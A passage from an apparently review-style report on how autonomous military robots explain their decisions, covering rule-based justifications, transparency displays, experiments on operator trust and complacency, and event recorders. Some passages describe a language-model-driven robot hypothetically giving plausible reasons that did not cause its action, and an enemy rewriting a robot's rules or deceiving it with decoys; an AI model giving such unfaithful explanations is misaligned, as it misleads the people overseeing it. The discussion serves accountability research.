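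This robot asked questions mostly because an order was incomplete. When someone told it to continue down the hallway, it asked how far it should go and whether it should head for something the person could see. The software learned its responses from transcripts of the earlier experiments. The ten people in the last experiment completed their tasks with it, and they could cancel and try again when it misunderstood. The software became the basis of JUDI, an Army speech interface that works without an internet connection. The project is better evidence than the spacecraft study that people can work with a robot that asks questions, but this robot asks a given question because the exchange resembles past conversations, without calculating what it would gain from the answer.

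### Rules that produce a justification

Asking a question can prevent a mistake, but a robot that has already acted needs a way to justify what it did. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for robots that plan their actions from explicit rules. In its example, a robot shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them. It could leave with both without paying, but it has a rule against stealing.

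The rules are in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (**G**) and "eventually" (**F**) to ordinary logic. The rule against stealing is

⟨*o*⟩. **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(*o*) ∧ ¬bought(*o*))

In words, it must always be false that the robot leaves the shop while holding an object *o* that it has not bought. The other rule is

⟨*o*⟩. **F** (leave ∧ holding(*o*))

which tells the robot to leave, eventually, with every object. The brackets around *o* mean that the robot counts violations object by object, so stealing two things is twice as bad as stealing one.

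Each rule also has a weight and a priority. For each priority, the robot calculates a violation cost by multiplying each violation by the rule's weight and adding up the results. It may break one rule to avoid a more heavily weighted violation of another with the same priority, but it may never break a higher-priority rule to satisfy lower-priority ones, however many there are. The robot then works out the course of action with the lowest violation cost. Here the rule against stealing has the higher priority, so the robot buys the glasses and leaves without the watch, breaking the lower-priority rule once.

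When someone asks why the robot did something, the software looks for a course of action in which it would not have done it. There are four possible results:

- The question may rest on a mistake. Someone who asks why the robot bought nothing learns that it bought the glasses.
- There may be no alternative. The robot could not have bought both things, and it says this was impossible.
- An alternative may be just as good. The robot could have bought the watch instead, and it says that this would have broken no more important rule.
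- The alternative may be worse. The robot could have left with both things, but only by stealing one. The person can then ask how it would have done this, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse.

The third answer is unusually transparent because it shows that the choice was arbitrary. An investigator who got this answer from a military robot would know that the robot's rules did not determine the choice, and could ask the people who wrote the rules whether they had meant to leave it open.

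Kasenberg and colleagues tested the answers on 89 people recruited online. Each person read five short dialogues with the shopping robot and rated three statements on a five-point scale: that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate, that they understood how it makes decisions, and that they trusted it to obey norms in a principled way. Some read the full answers. Others read vague ones, which referred to more important rules without naming them, or clumsy ones, which translated the logic into English almost word for word.

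The full answers scored significantly higher than both alternatives on the two statements about understanding, with large effects (F(2, 86) = 14.26 and 16.82, partial eta squared = 0.25 and 0.28). The effect on trust was smaller (F = 5.70, partial eta squared = 0.12). People trusted the robot more with the full answers than with the clumsy ones, but the difference between the full and vague answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.060). The paper nevertheless concludes that the full answers produced more trust than both alternatives. It reports no average ratings, so the size of the differences on the five-point scale is unclear.

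These ratings measure how well people felt they understood. Participants did not have to predict what the robot would do next, spot a mistake in its account, or say who was responsible for it, so the study did not measure accountability either.

*Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, a companion paper by Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), describes another limitation of the method. The planner can follow more complicated rules than the language software can express, so a robot could obey a rule that it could not put into words. The language software can handle "always" or "eventually" with a string of conditions that use "and" or "not", but it cannot yet handle "or".

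The companion paper describes a robot whose rules people can change by talking to it. A Soldier could say, "You must not enter the compound," and the robot would add the rule. People can also ask the robot what it would have done if a rule had not applied. Before a mission, this could help an officer discover that dropping a rule would send the robot through a village.

But the software gives a new rule priority over all the old ones. A hurried order to keep moving could then take priority over protecting civilians, and an enemy who got hold of the robot might be able to rewrite its rules. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest allowing only trusted users to remove rules and making some moral rules permanent. An army would also need a record of who changed which rules, since the robot might otherwise give an accurate justification based on a rule that nobody admits adding.

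### The casualty robot's three options

The same method works for a simplified version of the invented case, in which the unarmed robot can drive through the compound, go around over open ground, or wait at the gate for instructions. Suppose its programmers have given it three rules. The top-priority rule forbids entering a protected place, such as an inhabited farm. The other two share a lower priority. One forbids taking a casualty across open ground and has a weight of 2, and the other forbids keeping him waiting and has a weight of 3.

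The penalty for each option is a pair of numbers, with violations of the top-priority rule first and the weighted total for the lesser rules second.

| Option | Rule it may break | Cost if the robot recognises the farm | Cost if it mistakes the farm for a warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the compound | Do not enter a protected place | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Over open ground | Do not expose the casualty | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
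| Wait at the gate | Do not delay the casualty | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |

The robot compares the first numbers, and the second only to break a tie. If it recognises the farm, it rejects the compound, because 1 is more than 0. It then chooses open ground over waiting, because 2 is less than 3, and goes around. If the medic asks why it didn't take the shorter route, it can reply that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule, which it can name.

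This answer is both a contrastive explanation and a justification, and it also reveals a decision people made about priorities. With these priorities, the robot would keep out of the compound even if crossing the open ground had a penalty of 50 and waiting had a penalty of 100 because the casualty would certainly die. Some people would endorse that and others would find it monstrous, but an inquiry would know to question whoever set the priorities. This is probably the most useful thing rule-based justification could do for accountability.

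Now suppose the robot's vision software mistakes the farm for a disused warehouse. No rule forbids entering a warehouse, so the penalty for driving through falls to (0, 0) and the robot takes that route. When asked afterwards which rules it broke, it reports that it broke none. It explains that it didn't go over open ground because this would have broken a rule. These answers match the robot's calculation exactly, but they are wrong because it drove through a family's yard.

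An explanation can therefore be faithful to the process that produced an action and still be false. The casualty robot acted on a false belief, and its explanation repeats that belief. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, report a common assumption that robots do not lie and that their knowledge is always correct, so people may be slow to notice the error. Someone who correctly assumed that the casualty robot does not lie could easily accept that its knowledge is correct too.

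A better answer would include the robot's classification of the compound as a warehouse, but the methods that Kasenberg and colleagues describe deal with rules, actions and alternatives. To learn why the robot classified it that way, someone would have to examine the vision software, which in a modern robot is usually a neural network with no rules to list.

### Known surroundings and certain results

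Like Arnold and colleagues' simulation, this method assumes that the surroundings are known and that each action has only one possible result. Kasenberg and colleagues call the second assumption restrictive. Without it, a single alternative could turn out in many ways, and the robot would have to compare all of them to answer one "why" question. They also leave open how a robot should explain a bad outcome due to chance.

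One way to add probabilities is to use expected costs. In the original version of the case, the robot was 70 per cent confident that the compound was unoccupied, which leaves a 30 per cent chance that someone was there. The expected cost of entering, at the top priority, is therefore 0.3. Because this is more than 0, the robot keeps out, which seems to be the right result.

However, strict priorities make this unworkable. If the robot were 99.9 per cent sure that the compound was empty, the expected cost would be 0.001, which is still more than 0, so the robot would take the casualty across any amount of open ground to avoid the compound. The designers would have to choose a probability below which the robot ignores the risk, or allow some trade-off between the priorities. Either choice would be a moral decision about how much danger to civilians is acceptable, and the robot's justification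 would need to mention it.

In a later paper, *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) present software that can check a plan against any one of three moral principles. Under deontology, as they define it, a plan must contain no inherently bad action. Under utilitarianism, it must lead to one of the best outcomes available. Under a do-no-harm principle, it must not cause a bad outcome. A user can propose a different plan, and the software constructs that plan and explains how it compares with the original.

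In an online study of 245 people, the explanations changed what participants expected the robot to decide in a new dilemma. Stating the alternative explicitly made no significant difference, perhaps because participants had already worked it out.

The same plan may satisfy one principle and violate another. If the casualty robot waits at the gate and the Soldier dies of his wounds, it has not violated the do-no-harm principle, because nothing it did caused his death. A utilitarian would condemn the delay if driving on would have saved him without harming anyone else. The software lets users switch between principles, which is useful for exploring a plan before the robot carries it out. After an accident, however, someone could also use it to search for a principle that the plan happened to satisfy. Investigators should therefore ask which principle the robot was following at the time, because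 other principles may help them judge the plan but do not explain why the robot chose it.

### Event recorders

An event recorder would help with a robot's mistaken beliefs, because it stores both what the sensors detected and what the software concluded. Winfield and Jirotka proposed such a recorder, which they called an ethical black box. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) compare their own design to it. They intended their design for civilian nuclear sites, and it had not yet been built.

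In their architecture, all the robot's information passes through one central unit. A decision-making program in that unit turns sensor readings into beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and uses these beliefs to choose among plans that people wrote in advance. An explaining program stores the raw readings, the resulting belief, the chosen plan and what triggered it. Neural networks may help with limited tasks such as recognising objects, but they do not make the main decisions.

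Luckcuck and colleagues imagine a rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. It detects an obstacle on the way to one waypoint and goes to a different waypoint instead. If the operator asks why, the rover can describe the obstacle and show a picture of it, since the operator may see that it is only a shadow. The casualty robot could similarly have shown the squad leader its image of the "warehouse", perhaps with smoke rising from the chimney. If nobody had time to look at the image then, an investigator could examine it later.

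The rover can also reason through an instruction without moving. An inspector might ask why it can't go to a certain point, and the rover would reply that the point is too close to a waste drum. An army could question a supply robot in the same way before sending it out, to check that it would refuse to enter a marked clinic. The check would show that the robot applies the rule to clinics it knows about, but not that it can recognise a clinic.

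Unlike an explanation, a recorder doesn't depend on the robot having understood the scene, and its contents don't have to be intelligible to a Soldier under fire. An investigator can also use it to check the robot's explanations. If the casualty robot's explanation is that it chose its route for the patient's sake, the stored route calculations will show whether his condition was included. For this purpose, an army should probably keep the recorder separate from the software that writes the explanations. In Luckcuck and colleagues' proposed design, the same program does both jobs, so one fault could corrupt both the explanation and the record needed to check it.

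Recorders have weaknesses in war. A drone that destroys a robot may also destroy its memory, and radio jamming may prevent the robot from sending a copy. The enemy may capture the robot and its stored data. Even an intact recording contains only the information that reached the robot, and an engineer may need days to interpret it.

The dialogue experiments that Marge and colleagues describe show that detailed records are feasible, at least indoors. The researchers kept the participants' speech, all the robot's messages, its maps and navigation commands, and 5,785 photographs. The Army has since worked on something similar for use in the field. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025), a set of tools under development lines up a robot's video, position and other data so that Soldiers can determine when and why it deviated from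 the plan. The stated purpose is to correct the robot's behaviour. Investigators could use the same data in an inquiry if the Army kept it and gave them access, but the Army does not commit to either in the announcement, which includes no test results.

### Robots run by language models

Since 2021, researchers have increasingly turned to large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of writing. The same 2025 announcement describes Army robots that use generative AI to talk with Soldiers and report what an attack has destroyed. Such robots can understand far more ways of phrasing an order than robots with fixed templates, and their reports are easier to read.

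A language model can answer almost any "why" question, even without access to the cause. If it explains the routes chosen by a planner that only minimises distance, it may still cite the casualty's need for surgery, because people often give such reasons and the conversation has mentioned surgery. The rule-based robot could also describe the yard incorrectly, but its explanation would at least show what it had calculated.

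How serious this problem is depends on what the language model does. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) uses one mainly as a translator. The model turns a person's words into symbols and the robot's symbols back into words, while a separate program, built on an older architecture called Soar, controls the robot and coordinates its reasoning and learning. An engineer can inspect the reasons for an action because they exist outside the language model. But if the model mistranslated "keep clear of the farm" as a mild preference, the robot would follow and later explain a rule that the squad leader never gave. The squad leader could notice the error if the robot repeated the order back from its stored symbols instead of the original words.

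In other robots, a model of this type controls movement directly. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) connects DIARC to OpenVLA, a model that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces seven numbers that specify the robot's next action. Between input and output, the model passes through 33 internal states of 4,096 numbers each. It has no list of rules or costs that a person could read. The researchers therefore ran the model in a simulation and used its internal states to infer facts that DIARC could store as beliefs.

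This is a promising way to recover something like the explicit beliefs that Gervits relied on, but a fact may be detectable in the model's internal states without having influenced the action. For example, DIARC might detect in those states that a gate was open and cite this as the reason for driving through, even though the model would also have driven at a closed gate.

Another approach is to restrict what the language model may say. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) ties the model's explanations to an ontology, an explicit scheme of the kinds of things in the robot's world and how they are related. This should make it harder for the model to give reasons that are not in the robot's knowledge, but it would not correct errors in that knowledge. If the robot has stored the farm as a warehouse, even a well-grounded explanation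 will repeat the mistake.

Engineers can test a robot's stated reason by changing the fact it cites and seeing whether the robot still does the same thing. If the casualty robot says it crossed the yard because the patient needed surgery, they can rerun the situation in a simulator with a patient who has a sprained ankle. If the robot still crosses the yard, the patient's condition probably made no difference, and the explanation was wrong. Engineers would need to repeat this test in many situations, since a reason may matter in only some of them. They would also need a recording good enough to recreate the original situation.

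## Experiments on how explanations affect people who work with robots

An accurate explanation does not help if the recipient misreads it or takes it as a reason to stop checking. The online study of rule-based justifications asked people whether they felt they understood the robot, but not what they would do next. Other experiments have measured decisions as well as opinions. Nearly all of them used computer simulations, usually with students or other civilians, and the US military paid for much of the work.

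### The Army's model of transparency

Many of these experiments follow a model from the Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from a theory of how people keep track of a changing situation: they perceive what is there, comprehend what it means, and project what will happen next. The model sorts the information a robot should display into three matching levels:

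- Level 1 covers the robot's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, their likelihood and its uncertainty about them.

At level 1, the casualty robot in the invented case would show its route through the compound. At level 2, it would add that this is the shortest route and that its map shows no farm. At level 3, it would predict its arrival time and estimate a 30 per cent chance that somebody is in the compound.

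Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and the predicted outcome may be enough. But the casualty robot's display would then omit level 2, which includes the missing farm.

The purpose of the model is trust calibration. Chen and colleagues stress that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since a display that reveals an unreliable robot should make people trust it less. They classify an operator's decisions by whether the robot was right:

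| | The Soldier accepts the robot's plan | The Soldier overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is right | Proper use | Disuse, caused by too little trust |
| The robot is wrong | Misuse, caused by too much trust | Proper disuse, if the Soldier's own plan is better |

They also distinguish compliance (following the robot's suggestion) from reliance, which depends on how many other sources the operator consults before deciding. A squad leader who looks only at the tablet relies heavily on the robot, even if he then rejects its route.

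By this standard, people trusting or obeying a robot more is not necessarily an improvement. To tell whether it is, researchers have to include cases where the robot is wrong and check whether people notice.

### Understanding a robot squad member

The Army tested the model on the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad and has no combat role. The robot weighs competing aims, such as saving time and saving resources, and shows its plans as icons that people can read at a glance.

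*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of the Army's research, describes an experiment on this robot by Selkowitz and colleagues. Participants watched a virtual landscape for threats while following the robot on its display. The review does not identify them as Soldiers. Each person completed the mission with each of four versions of the display, in varying order. The simplest showed the robot's position, goal and resources, and what it had detected around it. The second added the main reason for its actions, the third added its predictions, and the fourth added its uncertainty.

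The researchers asked questions to test whether people knew what the robot was doing, why, and what it would do next. People understood its reasons better with the third display than with the second, and predicted its future state better with the third than with either simpler display. The effects were modest, with the display accounting for 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in scores (η² = 0.061 and 0.066). Reported workload did not differ between displays.

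Predictions improved people's understanding of the robot's reasons, which is odd because the second display already showed the main motive. Perhaps a motive such as "save resources" makes more sense once people can see that the robot predicts a shortage.

Adding information about uncertainty to the display gave no further benefit. Trust was highest with the third display (η² = 0.097) and slightly, but not significantly, lower with the one that added uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two studies based on the model, also reports that trust rose with transparency but stopped rising when the interface included uncertainty.

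The rise in trust is hard to interpret. A better display does not improve the robot, so higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the robot too little before. The gain in understanding is more clearly a benefit, but it may depend on the details of the display. An early test, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), found no significant differences in situation awareness or workload, and trust rose in only one group.

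### Catching the robot's mistakes

A more demanding test is whether people can tell good advice from bad. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked college students to direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles in simulated military missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a fallback. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency: the basic plan, the plan with the agent's reasoning, and the plan with its reasoning, predictions and uncertainty.

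The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent. Participants were best at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice with the fullest display. They also trusted the agent more, but their workload and response times did not increase.

This is some of the best evidence for explaining actions before taking them, since the agent, like the casualty robot, erred because it lacked information that the person had.

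Two features of the experiment may have made the errors easier to catch than they would be in war. The agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gave the students good reason to check every plan, whereas a squad whose robot has failed once in a hundred journeys has much less reason to check. The students were also given the relevant information as part of the exercise, while the squad leader has to remember a patrol report under fire.

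The fullest display combined predictions with uncertainty, so the experiment could not show which of them helped. According to the 2018 review, Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with the two separated. Participants again performed best with the most information, including uncertainty, but they took longer to respond.

Information about uncertainty therefore helped people choose between plans, though it had not helped them follow the robotic mule. This may be because someone choosing between two routes needs to know how uncertain each one is, while someone watching a mule walk to a rally point can do little with that information.

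In their 2016 paper *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested explanations that a robot's software generated automatically. Participants carried out a simulated reconnaissance mission online. A robot scanned buildings for danger and advised them whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal. The researchers varied the robot's reliability and the content of its explanations.

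The explanations improved people's understanding of the robot, their trust in it and the team's performance, though the results varied with what the robot said. Performance is the most informative of these measures, particularly for the unreliable robot. People do best by obeying a robot that is always right, with or without an explanation, but if the robot sometimes misses a gunman, an explanation has to help them recognise when to ignore its advice.

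The participants were not Soldiers, and the only penalty for a simulated death was lost time. However, the study does answer the question, raised by the Army's displays, of whether explanations help only when a designer has written them with the right answer in mind.

### Over-reliance

An explanation can also encourage people to stop checking. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, studied this in two experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps one person manage several robots. Earlier research had found that people became complacent when RoboLeader was highly autonomous, and accepted its suggestions without enough scrutiny.

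Participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles through a simulated environment while doing several other tasks. RoboLeader sometimes recommended a change of route. In one condition it gave only the recommendation, and in another it added a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead". In the last, it also showed when it had received the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but none about the proposed alternative. Giving a reason reduced complacency and improved their choice of route without adding to their workload. But when the reason included the time, people did about as badly as they had with no reason. The researchers suspect the time was ambiguous, because a driver who reads "1 hour" might wonder whether the fog is an hour old or an hour away.

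People also reported more trust in the conditions where they were more complacent and performed worse. An army that chose among the three displays by operators' reported trust would have rejected the one with which they performed best.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and the benefit of giving reasons disappeared. People who had described themselves as prone to complacency did worse than others when RoboLeader gave reasons, whether or not it also gave the time. When it gave no reasons, the two groups were equally complacent. The reasons seemed to harm the complacency-prone participants more than they helped anyone.

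These results may mean that a reason is useful when it fills a gap in someone's knowledge. Participants in the first experiment knew little about the new route, so a reason gave them something to consider. In the second, participants could have compared the routes themselves, but a plausible reason may have led some of them not to.

The squad leader in the invented case is closer to the second situation, because he has his own information about the compound. If he reads on the tablet that the route is clear because the compound is unoccupied, he may treat this as a fact that somebody has checked.

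These results partly support Wood's suspicion that explanations could help some operators and make others complacent. They also suggest that no single amount of explanation suits everyone. An army could adjust the display to each user, but a complacency questionnaire filled in at a desk may be a poor predictor of how complacent the same Soldier will be after two nights without sleep.

More recent work has studied how the team works together as well as what the robot communicates. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, found first evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with an AI agent. This fits Wood's view that Soldiers learn how a machine behaves by working with it. It does not settle whether a robot's reasons make people complacent, because Verhagen compared ways of sharing the work.

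There is still little experimental evidence on how explanations affect people who work with robots, although armies may base designs on it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) systematically reviewed the literature on safety-critical work and included only 17 controlled experiments.

### After the robot has made a mistake

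Most early experiments on transparency used agents that never made mistakes. The last study of the Autonomous Squad Member, led by Julia Wright at the Army Research Laboratory, examined how seeing the robot fail affects people's trust in it. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the experiment but does not give the number of participants or effect sizes, and does not identify the participants as Soldiers.

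They watched several simulated teams of Soldiers, each with the robotic mule, move through a training course and respond to events. The Soldiers always responded correctly, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted the situation and did the wrong thing. It always gave an explanation that included its predicted outcome, and in some trials it also gave the logic behind its decision.

People who had seen the robot make a mistake rated it as less reliable and trusted it less, however much of the robot's reasoning they could see. Their ratings recovered slowly if it made no more mistakes, but they remained less confident in their own assessments of its reliability for the rest of the experiment. They also found the unreliable robot less likeable and less intelligent.

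The fuller explanations did increase trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information. Wright suggested that detailed reasoning might reduce the effects of unreliability for particular tasks, and that researchers still need to find out which ones.

The experiment compared a shorter explanation with a fuller one. Because every version of the robot gave some explanation, the results cannot show whether explaining a failure is better than staying silent. The loss of trust is also not necessarily a bad result. On Chen and colleagues' model, people ought to trust a robot less once they learn that it makes mistakes. An explanation that restored their trust without making the robot more reliable would have done harm.

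The slow recovery is more worrying. If the casualty robot drives into the farmyard because its map is missing a label, and an engineer corrects the map that night, the squad may still refuse to use the robot for the next casualty. An explanation of its logic would probably not persuade them, and perhaps it shouldn't. They might reasonably change their minds after seeing the robot avoid the farm on a practice run. Wright's experiment did not include such a repair, so it does not show how well an explanation works once someone has fixed the fault.

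### The time an explanation takes

Operators can't watch for the enemy while they are reading a robot's explanations. Chiou, Demir and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (2021), using a civilian search-and-rescue task with an unarmed robot. The 60 participants came from Arizona State University and the surrounding community. Most were students, and the average age was 22.

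The experiment took place in the video game *Minecraft*. A robot searched a partly collapsed building, and the participant followed it through a narrow video image, marking victims and structural damage on a paper map. They communicated by text. The "robot" was really a trained researcher who used scripted phrases and made no mistakes. Each participant completed two 20-minute missions. The second was harder because a wall collapsed and the team had to reach critically injured victims within 10 minutes.

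The robot sometimes had to leave its planned route because of a blocked passage or an unexpected opening. The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 15. The robot volunteered explanations to the first group, gave them to the second only when asked, and never gave them to the third. It also explained only when asked in the fourth group, but the training required those participants to start the conversation by asking it something.

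Chiou and colleagues expected volunteered explanations to work best because asking questions takes effort. A person who asks has to work out what information is missing, form a question, send it, watch for the reply and take it in, while someone who receives the information without asking only has to notice it and take it in.

The researchers added the training because most people in pilot tests did not ask at all. It made participants ask more questions, but mainly about where the robot was and what it was doing. They did not ask "why" more often than untrained participants whose robot also explained on request.

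The paper concludes that a moderate level of explanation, together with a robot that volunteers information, best supported the team. But the groups did not differ significantly in the proportion of victims correctly identified (F(3, 56) = 0.44, p = 0.73, partial η² = 0.02), the accuracy of the map (F(3, 56) = 1.93, p = 0.14, partial η² = 0.09), trust or workload. People whose robot volunteered explanations drew more accurate maps than those trained to ask questions (p = 0.02), but this was one of several pairwise comparisons, and the overall test had found no significant difference.

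The finding about moderate explanation comes from an exploratory analysis that looked for patterns across all four groups. If *x* is the number of explanations in a mission, its contribution to team performance in the fitted model was

0.46*x* − 0.23*x*²

The curve rises and then falls. If the coefficients refer to the raw number of explanations, the curve peaks at 0.46 ÷ (2 × 0.23), which is one explanation per mission. The corresponding curve for map accuracy peaks at about 1.1. "Moderate" would therefore mean about one explanation in 20 minutes.

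This doesn't show that one explanation is the right number. The researchers counted only replies to "why" questions, so the count also measures how often a participant was puzzled enough to ask. People who asked repeatedly may have done badly because they were already confused. The researchers also analyzed each person's two missions as if they came from different people, which makes the pattern look more certain than it is.

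The evidence about volunteered messages is mixed too. The model predicted that maps would be most accurate with a moderate number of them. For finding victims, however, the predicted curve fell and then rose as the number of messages increased, the opposite of the pattern expected if a moderate number were best.

Participants may have had little need for explanations in this task, because they could often see the blocked passage on the video and the robot made no errors for them to catch. Explanations might be much more useful when the robot is wrong and the operator cannot see what it detects.

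Tests of military displays better support the idea that explanations slow people down, though not all of them do. Stowers and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when they had more information. The 2018 review also cites a study by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, but slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

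Mercado and colleagues found no such delay, possibly because of the layout of their display. Their interface put much of the information on the map itself, with some text and a pie chart, while Stowers and colleagues moved most of it to a separate area below. If the layout made the difference, designers could reduce the delay without removing the explanation.

The finding about the burden of asking questions is probably the most relevant to the casualty robot. The squad leader is unlikely to ask why it has chosen the yard if he has not noticed a problem, and the link may fail before he gets a reply. The robot should therefore report, without being asked, that it cannot find the farm. It does not need to explain every turn in the road, which could cause him to miss the one message that matters.

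### Whom people blame

These measures of trust and performance do not show whether an explanation helps people assign responsibility. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys on blame, which is closer to accountability. Respondents read about a human drone pilot, an AI agent or an autonomous drone facing the same dilemma. Launching a missile at a terrorist compound would endanger a child, but cancelling the strike would risk a terrorist attack.

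Many respondents were unwilling to judge a machine morally, including about half of those who read about the autonomous drone. Those who were willing mostly applied the same standard to the human pilot and both machines, and thought that each should launch the missile. But they blamed the pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while the choice made less difference to how much they blamed the machines.

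Malle and colleagues attribute this to the military chain of command. Superiors had approved the strike, so respondents could see the pilot who launched it as following a legitimate decision and the pilot who cancelled it as going against one. Respondents seem to have been less ready to see a machine this way.

The surveys suggest that people judge an action partly by the justification they imagine for it. If a robot stated its justification, people might therefore blame it more or less for the same action and harm. The explanation could correct a false assumption about why the robot acted, but it could also help an army if a reference to approved orders made a bad decision look more acceptable.

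Verhagen studied the responsibility that people accept for themselves. His research used simulated teams of people and AI agents that faced morally sensitive decisions in firefighting. People preferred being more involved in these decisions to leaving more of them to the agent. They also accepted more moral responsibility when the agent explained the possible consequences.

This result is encouraging for supporters of explanation, because someone who knows that a route may lead through a family's home is likely to think harder about approving it. But people can also accept responsibility they don't deserve, as the squad leader might if the warning came too late for him to act on it.

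### What simulation leaves out

Participants in these experiments knew that nobody would be hurt. Those in the rescue study reported a heavy workload, averaging 24.5 on a scale that went up to 30, but a simulation cannot make people afraid of dying or make them care about the casualty as a squad cares about a friend. Fear might make Soldiers read an explanation more carefully because a mistake would be terrible, or it might make them accept the robot's plan immediately because they want the decision to be over. Experiments with students at a computer cannot show which is more likely.

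The simulated robots also had no enemy trying to fool them. Mercado and colleagues' agent was wrong because it lacked information, and the squad robot because it misunderstood an event. An enemy might build a decoy with the outline of a vehicle and a hot engine. A scout robot would then give those features as its reasons for reporting a vehicle, and its explanation would make the deception more convincing. People who had learned in training that good reasons usually meant good advice might be especially vulnerable.

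Real operations also involve many units, which may each understand events differently. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them researchers at the Army's laboratory, cite the Battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003. Communication between Marines, other ground forces and air support broke down, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake. In Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, American forces mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital for a Taliban target and bombed it, killing 42 people.

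These failures of human command involved no autonomous robots, but robots would work in the same conditions. The typical experiment gives one person one working display and does not test whether an explanation remains accurate after a tired operator repeats it over the radio to a commander, who passes it to a pilot.

Armies already have a procedure for checking that people understand each other. Madison and colleagues describe how subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent before they set out, and then explain in detail how they plan to carry it out. Researchers could have a robot do the same with an order it has partly misunderstood, and measure how often Soldiers spot the mistake.

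A Soldier who approves a route may also face an inquiry months later, whereas the participants' involvement ended with the questionnaires. Knowing that an inquiry is possible could change how he uses an explanation. He might reject sound advice because an override is easier to defend, or approve a doubtful plan because the log will show that the robot recommended it.

These experiments also did not ask people to carry out the inquiry. Researchers could study such an inquiry without a war by staging an accident with a known cause, such as a missing label on a map, and giving its records to experienced military investigators. Some investigators would also receive the robot's explanation, which would sometimes be wrong. The researchers could then measure how often each group found the real cause and identified the person who should answer for it.

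## Surveys and design studies with military personnel

Most participants in the experiments on explanation were students or other civilians, who will probably never work with a robot in combat. Other researchers have asked soldiers, officers and officer trainees what they would accept from autonomous systems, usually armed ones. If explainability is as critical in tactical environments as Gervits claimed, one might expect military personnel to ask for it.

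### What Soldiers told the Armaments Center

Between December 2023 and September 2024, researchers at the US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons, surveyed more than 130 Soldiers. Most were American. Some answered in person after field exercises and others online. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, summarise the answers to four questionnaires:

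- 88 people answered 15 open questions about fully autonomous lethal weapons.
- 140 people rated their agreement with 10 statements about battlefield robots, armed or unarmed.
- 22 people answered 18 questions about how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report of a person, a four-legged robot or a vehicle.
- 10 people answered 16 similar questions under stricter and looser rules for opening fire.

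Soldiers disagreed about lethal autonomous weapons. Some would never use one, some would accept one if a person gave permission or pulled the trigger, and some would let the AI identify and attack targets by itself. They were generally more comfortable with AI for non-lethal tasks such as surveillance. Mezzacappa and colleagues give no percentages for these positions, so it is unclear how many Soldiers would refuse.

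Much of what the Soldiers wanted would apply to any weapon, such as ease of use, ruggedness and resistance to malfunction. They worried about weather, batteries, lost connections and unexpected situations. They also wanted things specific to AI. The weapon had to distinguish targets from non-targets, and people had to be able to control it throughout an attack, especially through an emergency stop. It also had to convey its status, its conclusions and how it reached them, which Mezzacappa and colleagues call explainability. This directly supports Gervits, but the summary does not show how many Soldiers wanted the machine's reasons and how many only wanted to know whether it was working.

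In the open answers, Soldiers wanted at least 90 per cent accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 per cent for friendly troops and civilians. When asked about particular targets, they said they would act on an AI's report if its confidence was at least 60 per cent, and on average they wanted 70 to 80 per cent. Accuracy is how often the machine is right, while confidence is its estimate of how likely it is to be right about one object. A reported confidence of 80 per cent is useful only if the machine is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives that figure, so Soldiers need to know its record.

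Participants asked for much of the weapon's record, including success and failure rates on similar missions and results from independent testers. People who would decide whether to use the weapon also wanted to try it themselves in bad conditions, or to hear from Soldiers who had. An army can supply all of this before a mission even if the weapon never explains a decision.

### Eight soldiers and a robotic dog

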